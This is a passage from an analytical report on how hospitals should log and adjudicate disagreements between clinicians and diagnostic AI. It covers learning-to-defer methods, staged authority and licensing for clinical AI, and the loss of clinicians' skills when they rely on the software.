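Take the same 1,000 cases, with 120 disagreements. Adjudicators find that the AI was right in 70, the expert in 40 and neither in 10. The log holds the expert's view before and after seeing the AI's output:

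| Who was right at first | Cases | Expert yielded | Expert held firm | Ended correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 70 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Expert | 40 | 6 | 34 | 34 |
| Neither | 10 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 120 | 45 | 75 | 69 |

Always following the AI would have given 70 correct decisions, always following the expert's first view would have given 40, and the existing arrangement gave 69. The AI's advice therefore helped a great deal, but the committee can't tell whether the expert's veto did. When the expert kept their first view and one side was right, the AI was right 35 times and the expert 34 times. That one-case difference is too small to justify abolishing the veto, especially since 26 verdicts would be in doubt if reviewers differed on 22% of the 120 cases, as McCoy's reviewers did on responses.

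The expert could partly tell good advice from bad, accepting the AI's answer in half of the cases where the AI was right but only 15% of those where the expert was right. Most of the avoidable errors came from rejecting correct advice, which the expert did 35 times. The expert gave up a correct view to follow wrong advice six times.

That suggests asking a colleague to decide the 75 cases where the expert held firm. Either the expert or the software was right in 69 of them, and the expert was right in 34 of those, so a colleague who chose correctly more than half the time would improve on the present result. One who chose correctly 70% of the time would raise the total correct from 69 to about 83. The committee should also read the reasons for the 34 correct overrides, which may reveal facts the software could be given, and check how serious the errors were. The veto might be worth keeping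 if those 34 cases included most of the dangerous ones.

The raw override rate, 75 of 120 or 62.5%, would not have shown any of this. An expert who overrode the AI 75 times, rejecting all of its good advice and its advice in five of the cases where neither was right, would have ended with no correct decisions. An expert with the same number of overrides who rejected all of the bad advice would have ended with 85.

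### Training the software on overrides

In *Learning from Disagreement*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (April 2026) proposed using overrides as training data. Developers already train chatbots on people's preferences between two answers. An override is a similar comparison, made by an expert about a real patient whose later health the hospital may be able to observe.

They sort overrides into five kinds because there is something different to learn from each. If the clinician knew something the system did not, developers should give the system that information. If both had the same facts and the clinician disagreed, the recommendation may need to change. Developers can learn nothing about medicine from an override made for lack of time. If the clinician was following a local protocol, developers should add it to the system. In the fifth kind, the clinician lacks the skill or confidence to carry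 out a sound recommendation and needs support.

Confusing that last kind with real disagreement could make the software worse. Suppose 35 of 50 clinicians refer heart-failure patients to a cardiologist because they have never started the recommended drug themselves, while the 15 most experienced clinicians prescribe it. Software that counted every response equally would learn to stop recommending the drug. Singh and colleagues would give more weight to capable clinicians. To outvote the other 35 in a simple weighted vote, each of the 15 would have to count more than 2.3 times as much as each of the others (35 divided by 15). But if those 15 shared a bad habit, the weighting would reinforce it, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge.

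The weakest part of the proposal is its measure of capability, which rates clinicians more highly when the current model predicts their decisions well. A doctor who is right where the model is wrong would therefore get a lower rating, and the doctor's corrections would count for less. Singh and colleagues recognise this circularity and would check the trained model against patients' outcomes, but outcome data have all the gaps described above. They also warn that once the software stops making a recommendation, nobody can accept or reject it, so the log will contain no new evidence that dropping it was a mistake.

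In the worked example, the expert was right in only 34 of the 75 overrides, so software trained to copy them all without adjudication would learn a wrong answer 41 times. It would also treat ten of its own wrong answers as confirmed because the expert had yielded. Training on the adjudicated answers would avoid most of these errors, but it requires someone to adjudicate the disagreements.

Singh and colleagues report no results yet. They all work at Altitude and developed the framework as part of its efforts to improve clinicians' capability. Altitude's job advert *Virtual Physician* describes a platform that combines "performance insights" with "adaptive guidance". Singh and colleagues argue that useful override data come only from live clinical use and that starting early brings a compounding advantage, conclusions that would benefit a company with such a platform.

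The paper also favours paying for outcomes, as in ACCESS, a programme for US Medicare patients with chronic conditions. Nearly 200 organisations were taking part when it began in July 2026 (O'Reilly, *CMS ACCESS Model launches in July*). Payment depends on whether a patient reaches a target, such as controlled blood pressure, within a year. But the paper roughly estimates that software would make two or three recommendations per patient each week, or more than 100 a year, and a single yearly result can hardly show which of those the doctor was right to reject. For now, hospitals should use overrides to find possible faults, and test any change on adjudicated cases before exposing patients to it.

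### Who reads the log, and what they may do with it

The reviewers should include people who receive the alerts. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a panel at the Mayo Clinic with more than 30 members, including doctors, nurses, pharmacists, managers and software analysts. In the first half of 2023, 11 of about 1,500 interruptive alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides, so the panel could review the alerts behind much of the problem in one session.

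One of the 11 alerts warned that a patient's isolation precautions didn't match their infection. Overrides rose sharply in April 2023, mostly at one site, around the time Mayo ended universal masking. Analysts found no fault in the alert's logic. Override counts alone would not have explained the problem, but interviews revealed that bedside nurses considered the check to be the infection-control team's job. The reviewers recommended sending the alert only to that team.

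Mayo asks whoever requested a new alert to report on it within three months, which is too long to leave a dangerous fault in place. A reasonable timetable would be to review within a day any disagreement that harmed or nearly harmed a patient, read comments daily, and adjudicate a sample every month. Each alert needs a named owner with the authority to change it or switch it off.

Clinicians will probably be less candid if they expect the log to be used against them. Wright and colleagues note that one purpose of an override reason is to document the prescriber's thinking in case of a malpractice claim. For that purpose, "Benefit outweighs risk" is a safer entry than "I have never started this drug". Singh and colleagues' design depends on clinicians admitting such gaps in their experience, yet it includes a dashboard that shows supervisors each clinician's weak areas. None of these studies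 measured how fear of discipline or lawsuits changes what people write.

A hospital can reduce the conflict by separating facts from comments. The AI's output, the clinician's decision and the clinical reasons for it belong in the medical record, where an injured patient can obtain them. Reviewers' verdicts and comments about the software can go in the log. Noori and colleagues suggest keeping the log outside the legal medical record, but that alone may not stop a court from ordering its disclosure. The hospital should get legal advice before it promises confidentiality.

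The hospital could give the committee cases without clinicians' names and show clinicians their own results privately. A separate disciplinary procedure could identify a clinician when there is evidence of falsified entries, recklessness or repeated serious harm. Managers should not set targets for override rates, since a doctor can meet a target by accepting an alert and reversing the order an hour later.

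## Setting and revising how far to defer

A hospital can learn from an adjudicated log how often the software and the clinicians were each right. It then has to turn that record into a rule for the next patient, and revise the rule when the software or the staff change. A single rule such as "follow the software on lung nodules" treats all those patients alike, although a model may be excellent for some and poor for others.

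### Learning to defer

One way to decide case by case is learning to defer, in which developers train a system to either answer a case itself or hand it to an expert. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, set out a version that later researchers have built on. One part of the system gives answers and another decides whether to use them. Training penalizes the system for its own mistakes on the cases it keeps and for the expert's mistakes on the cases it hands over, so it learns which cases each tends to get wrong.

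Let x stand for everything the system has on a case. Let A(x) be the expected loss if the AI answers, E(x) the expected loss if the expert answers, and k the cost of the expert's time. The system should hand the case over when

A(x) > E(x) + k

*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) gives a rule of the same form, with k as a threshold that stops the system from deferring too often. If all mistakes are equally bad and the expert's time is free, the rule picks whichever of the two is more likely to be right about this patient.

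Suppose again that a missed cancer does 30 units of harm and a needless work-up does 1. On similar scans, the AI misses a cancer in 2% of cases and raises a false alarm in 10%, so A(x) is 0.02 × 30 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.70. The radiologist misses a cancer in 1% and raises a false alarm in 15%, so E(x) is 0.45. If the radiologist's time adds 0.15, the total for handing over is 0.60, which is less than 0.70, so the system should hand the scan to the radiologist. The AI makes fewer mistakes on these scans (12% against 16%), but it misses twice as many cancers.

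The answer can change during a single shift. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. If the radiologist in the example raised 11 more false alarms per 100 scans, handing over would cost 0.71 and the AI should keep the case. Mou and colleagues built a system that tracks the expert's recent results and adjusts. It did better than a version that ignored time, though the experts in those tests were simulated. In a hospital, the system would get evidence about the expert only from the cases it hands over, and only after someone has verified the answers. Once it stops sending scans to a tired radiologist, it cannot detect that the radiologist has recovered.

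Research on learning to defer often uses simulated experts, but *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used real radiologists' readings of 324 chest X-rays. The AI alone was right 92.0% of the time, radiologists alone 91.9%, and radiologists who saw the AI's output 92.3%. Ordinary learning to defer, in which the system either decides a case itself or hands it to a radiologist, scored 92.0%, no better than the AI alone. When the system could also hand over a case and show the radiologist the AI's output, accuracy rose to 97.5%, and a radiologist had to read only 38% of the cases.

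That is a surprisingly large gain from one extra option, but it comes from a small set of images, and the researchers had to pool several radiologists into one imaginary expert. The best version could choose well from just the name of the finding, such as a fracture or an enlarged heart, without the image. If that holds up elsewhere, a hospital could write its deferral rule on a sheet of paper, with one line per finding.

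A system that takes account of its own uncertainty may need the expert less often. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri tested this on detecting fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays (*Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, 2022). Their system referred 36% of patients to the expert, while a version without the uncertainty information referred 69% at the same F1 score (a measure that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value).

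### CoDoC and the tests since

*Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) presents CoDoC, an early medical example from Google DeepMind. CoDoC works with an existing diagnostic model without retraining it. It needs the model's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis for each patient in a set of past cases. From these it works out the score ranges in which the clinician does better. It might find that the model is more reliable below 0.1 and above 0.8, and the clinician in between. A new patient with a score of 0.4 would then go to the clinician.

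On past UK mammograms, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than two readers with arbitration, without missing more cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. In tuberculosis screening, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% with three of five commercial AI products, so a hospital can't assume it will work with the product it has bought. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* applied a similar idea to liver scarring and reduced the number of scans radiologists had to assess by 74% to 92%. The radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, and the model was better at recognising early scarring.

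These results come from stored cases, and Dvijotham and Cemgil describe CoDoC's setting as hypothetical. Radiologists who know the software has kept the easy scans may read the remaining ones differently. Nobody seems to have published a prospective test of CoDoC.

The closest large trial is MASAI, in which the software only chose whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports detection rates of 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. The same review reports that in ScreenTrustCAD, AI alone led to about as many cancer diagnoses as two radiologists (ratio 0.98, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04). A panel of radiologists still decided which women to recall in that trial.

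### Keeping the software silent

A simpler method is to show no output for patients on whom the model is unreliable. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Google's software recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer type of scanner and 6.3% of those imaged on an older type from the same manufacturer. Until the newer scanner has its own threshold, a hospital could leave those images to two human readers, as it already must for images the software can't process.

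Switching the software off for a group of patients helps only if clinicians do better without it on that group. Suppose the software is right for 65 of 100 patients with a rare condition, and clinicians would follow it. Switching it off gains 15 correct answers if the clinicians alone would be right for 80, but loses five if they would be right for only 60. When a model does poorly on a group of patients, the group is often hard for clinicians too.

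A hospital that checks the software's accuracy in many patient groups will also find some where it looks poor by chance. In the UK study, the software's sensitivity for women of mixed ethnicity was about five percentage points below the first reader's, but so few of the 1,132 women had cancer that the difference may not be real. Turning off the software for these women on that evidence could deny them a useful second reader. The hospital should first confirm the weakness on new cases. If it does turn off the software for a group, the display should read "not assessed", because staff could mistake a blank space for an all-clear.

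### How many disagreements justify a change

The rules so far assume that the hospital already has good estimates of who is right. Suppose it will let the AI prevail in some kind of disagreement if the AI is right more often than the expert. A coin toss would give 50%. If the AI's true success rate is p, the number of adjudicated disagreements needed to tell it from 50% is about

n = [1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)²

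The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting one that does. For p = 0.60, the numerator is (0.98 + 0.41)², or about 1.94, and the denominator is 0.01, so the hospital needs 194 disagreements. It would need 47 if the AI were right 70% of the time and 783 if the AI were right 55% of the time.

In the worked example of 1,000 logged cases, one side was right in 110 of the disagreements, so collecting 194 such disagreements would take about 1,760 cases. To judge the expert's veto, the committee can count only the disagreements in which the expert held firm. One side was right in 69 of those, so collecting 194 would take about 2,800 cases. A busy screening service might see that many in weeks, while a small intensive care unit might need years.

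If reviewers pick the wrong winner in 10% of cases, a true success rate of 60% looks like 58%, and the number of cases needed rises from 194 to 305. Testing the log every month and stopping at the first significant result also makes a false positive more likely. Five evenly spaced tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, raise the overall chance to about 14%. The hospital should therefore fix the review date in advance or require stronger evidence at each test.

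### A separate limit for grave errors

An AI that is right in 116 of 194 disagreements with an expert has passed the test. Most hospitals would still not want it to prevail if four of its 78 errors could have killed someone and none of the expert's 116 errors could have.

Errors should be weighted by harm, but grave errors are so rare that the weighted average is unreliable. If a hospital sees no grave error in n disagreements, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (the upper end of a 95% confidence range). For 194 disagreements, that is 1.5%. To rule out a rate above one in 1,000, the hospital would need about 3,000 disagreements without a grave error.

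Even large trials collect rare events slowly. Among the nearly 106,000 women in the MASAI trial, there were only about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* reports 27% fewer aggressive subtypes in the AI group, but that percentage must be based on even fewer cases.

The hospital should list in advance the errors it considers grave, such as recommending a drug to which the patient has a known severe allergy, and set a limit on how many it will tolerate before it withdraws the software's authority. It can also test the software on invented dangerous cases instead of waiting for real ones. The limit should take account of how often clinicians make the same errors. If doctors overlook a severe allergy once in 2,000 orders and the software does so once in 10,000, withdrawing the software after one such error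 would leave patients worse off.

### What resets the count

An update to the model can make some of the old evidence irrelevant, but the hospital can test the new version on the 194 stored cases, whose answers it already has. It must also run the new version on cases in which the old version agreed with the clinician, because the new one may disagree there and reviewers will have to settle those disputes. The stored cases should include some that the vendor has never received, since an update trained on the test cases would look better than it is. These tests won't show how staff react to the new version.

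An unchanged model can perform worse when patients or equipment change. Google's researchers set their software's thresholds using historical data, mostly from 2015 and 2016, then ran it silently at two London screening services in 2023. It flagged 11.3% of women for recall at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. The software ranked mammograms by suspicion as well as before, but the thresholds were too low. After about two weeks, the researchers raised them, and the software's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%.

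They noticed quickly because recalls are easy to count. A loss of sensitivity would have been much harder to spot, because only 73 of the 9,266 women had a cancer that screening detected, and the software's and readers' results both varied a lot from week to week. If the software had found 80% of such cancers instead of 90%, it would have missed about seven more over the whole period.

How far to defer to the AI also depends on which experts it disagrees with. In the Singapore mammography study, the AI was right more often when it disagreed with junior residents than when it disagreed with consultants. If consultants take over the night shift from residents, an AI success rate calculated from the residents' disputes no longer applies.

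### Four stages of authority

These requirements fit a staged procedure. The hospital applies it separately to each kind of decision.

| Stage | Who decides | Move up if | Move back if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | The clinician, without seeing the output | Accuracy and the number of alerts meet targets on the hospital's own patients, and invented dangerous cases expose no grave error | The data feed fails (switch the software off) |
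| Advice | The clinician, after seeing the output | The AI wins clearly more than half of at least 194 adjudicated disagreements, and grave errors stay within the limit | Clinicians do worse with the advice than without it |
| Arbitration | A third person, when the two disagree | The AI's answers prove at least as good as the arbitrators' decisions, including on the worst errors | The AI's success rate falls to about half, or patients wait too long |
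| AI decides with audit | The AI, for a narrow class of cases | No further stage | Grave errors exceed the limit, or the vendor installs an update nobody has tested |

Not every tool should move to the last stage. A tool should stay at the advice stage when the choice depends on what the patient wants. The law may also forbid the last stage.

Reducing the AI's authority should take less evidence than increasing it, because waiting for another 194 disagreements could expose many patients to a failing system. One possible trigger is that the AI is right in seven or fewer of the latest 20 disagreements. If its true success rate were still 60%, that would happen in about 2% of batches, or about once in four years with one batch a month. If the rate had dropped to 30%, it would happen in 77%. Because a false alarm would needlessly reduce the software's authority, the hospital should quickly check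 whether anything went wrong and restore that authority if nothing did.

To move back to relying less on an AI tool, a hospital also needs people who can do the tool's work. Bruce (2026), in *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems*, reports that hospital technology leaders, including Hasan Ahmad of Parkview Health, now design the off-switch before they launch a tool. But if software has replaced half of the people who read a department's scans, switching it off helps only if the hospital can quickly find others to read them.

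At the last stage, no expert reviews ordinary cases, so disagreements no longer come to light in them. Auditors have to recreate these disagreements by judging a random sample of cases before they see the AI's answers. Even if an audit of 300 decisions finds no grave errors, the true rate of grave errors could still be 1%, so the hospital should add cases with a high risk of serious harm to the sample.

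### A licence for AI

Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed a national version of this progression in JAMA in April 2026. *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (Hodges, 2026) reproduces the article's opening, which defines autonomous clinical AI as agents that make decisions about care without a clinician reviewing each case. Although Wachter and Emanuel later disagreed in public about how soon AI will do better without doctors, they agree on how it should qualify for autonomy.

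In an interview with Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, Bergman described how the scheme would work in a rural clinic that has lost its doctors. The AI would first have to match or beat the median recent human candidate on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam and on any relevant specialty exam. It would then treat a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed its cases. If it did well, it would receive a licence for a defined range of work in that setting, perhaps taking medical histories and recommending next steps but not prescribing. The licence would last a year or two, with continued monitoring. A new federal office would run the scheme, and developers' fees would pay for it.

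The supervised period resembles the advice stage, and both schemes limit what the AI may do. The exams add little, because a model can pass them and still fail with real patients, for the same reasons that written cases are a weak test. A one-year licence is also a poor fit for software that the vendor may update every month, unless each update triggers a new check. The published description leaves out the hard parts: how many supervised cases would be enough and what would count as a grave error.

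But under a national licence, a federal office could pool results from hundreds of clinics, while a small clinic will never collect 194 adjudicated disagreements about a rare problem on its own. Bergman still calls local validation "nonnegotiable" and cites Epic's sepsis model as the reason. If the alternative to the AI is a wait of several weeks, as in his rural example, E(x) in the deferral rule has to include the harm of waiting, and the AI can be worth using even if a doctor would do better.

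Other proposals follow the same analogy with training doctors. In November 2025, Eric Bressman and three colleagues argued for licensing AI, according to Penn LDI. *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools* (Craven, 2026) describes a plan from David Blumenthal of Harvard and Bakul Patel of Google that includes supervised practice and regular reassessment. The Cicero Institute's *Unleashing Clinical AI* sorts systems by how independently they act and, separately, by how dangerous the condition is. The second scale is useful because an error in routine preventive care leaves more time for correction than one in an emergency.

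### When deference weakens the expert

Every stage except silent running relies on people who can recognise when the AI is wrong, and they may lose that ability if they practise it less. That loss could then justify deferring to the AI even more. If the AI's success rate in disagreements rises from 60% to 70% over two years, the software may have improved or the doctors may have become worse. The hospital can check by testing both on the same stored cases each year, with the doctors working unaided.

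The best-known evidence comes from a colonoscopy study that Budzyń and colleagues published in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology in 2025. Four Polish centres introduced AI that marks possible polyps on the screen, then used it on some days and not on others. The researchers counted how often 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become bowel cancer. The endoscopists did so in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 145 of the 648 examinations they did without it (22.4%) in the three months after. The drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

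The study can't show that lost skill caused the drop, because other things changed between the two periods it compares. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the endoscopists may have been more rushed. They found an adenoma in 25.3% of the 734 examinations with AI, which is also lower than before they had AI, although that difference could be chance. Weaker skills could have lowered both detection rates, but so could healthier patients or rushed examinations. Three months is also a short time for someone who has done thousands of colonoscopies to lose much skill.

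Much of the later work measures concern about losing skills. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey of US health workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. *Ekspert frygter kunstig intelligens* (Christensen, 2026) reports that Denmark's Council on Ethics shares this concern. The trials of wrong advice described earlier show that doctors follow bad suggestions, but they don't show skill loss, because a doctor can follow a bad suggestion on the first day with a new tool.

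*Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reported in October that hospitals were adding safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement. Banner Health takes a stricter approach with trainees, scrutinising every AI tool before they can use it, according to *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026). Trainees need separate attention because they may never acquire a skill that an older colleague could recover after losing it.

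Some skills may not be worth preserving. In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, Nabil Chehade of the MetroHealth System recalls worrying that surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not be able to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Within 15 or 20 years, he says, they could handle many of those complications without opening it. His example is more reassuring about surgical technique than about judgement. A hospital that relies on doctors to overrule the software needs them to be good at the task the software does. If the hospital lets the AI decide and audits its decisions, only the auditors and whoever takes over during a failure need that skill, but they will need extra practice because their ordinary work no longer provides it.

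### Practice without AI

The obvious remedy is for doctors to work without the AI some of the time, but their patients then lose whatever benefit it brings. A hospital that does 5,000 colonoscopies a year might leave the AI off for 10% of them so that its doctors get practice. In the Polish study, examinations with AI found an adenoma 2.9 percentage points more often than those without it in the same period. That difference could be chance, but if it is real, the hospital would miss adenomas in about 15 more patients a year. Most adenomas never become cancer, but the patients would have reason to object if nobody had asked them before leaving the AI off.

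Suppose the practice fully prevented a six-point loss of skill. If the AI were unavailable for two weeks a year, the hospital would do about 190 examinations without it, and endoscopists who had kept their skill would find adenomas in about 12 more patients. That benefit alone would not quite outweigh the downside of the practice. The practice would be worthwhile if it also made endoscopists better when they use the AI, but nobody has shown that it does.

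Doctors can practise reading scans and other stored images without depriving patients of the AI's help. Under the protocol for cases that can wait, the doctor already reads the image before seeing the AI's answer, so the patient benefits from both readings. Endoscopists can't easily do the same, because a second look means passing the instrument again. They could practise on recorded examinations with known answers, which puts no patient at risk, but finding polyps in a video doesn't let them practise steering the camera.
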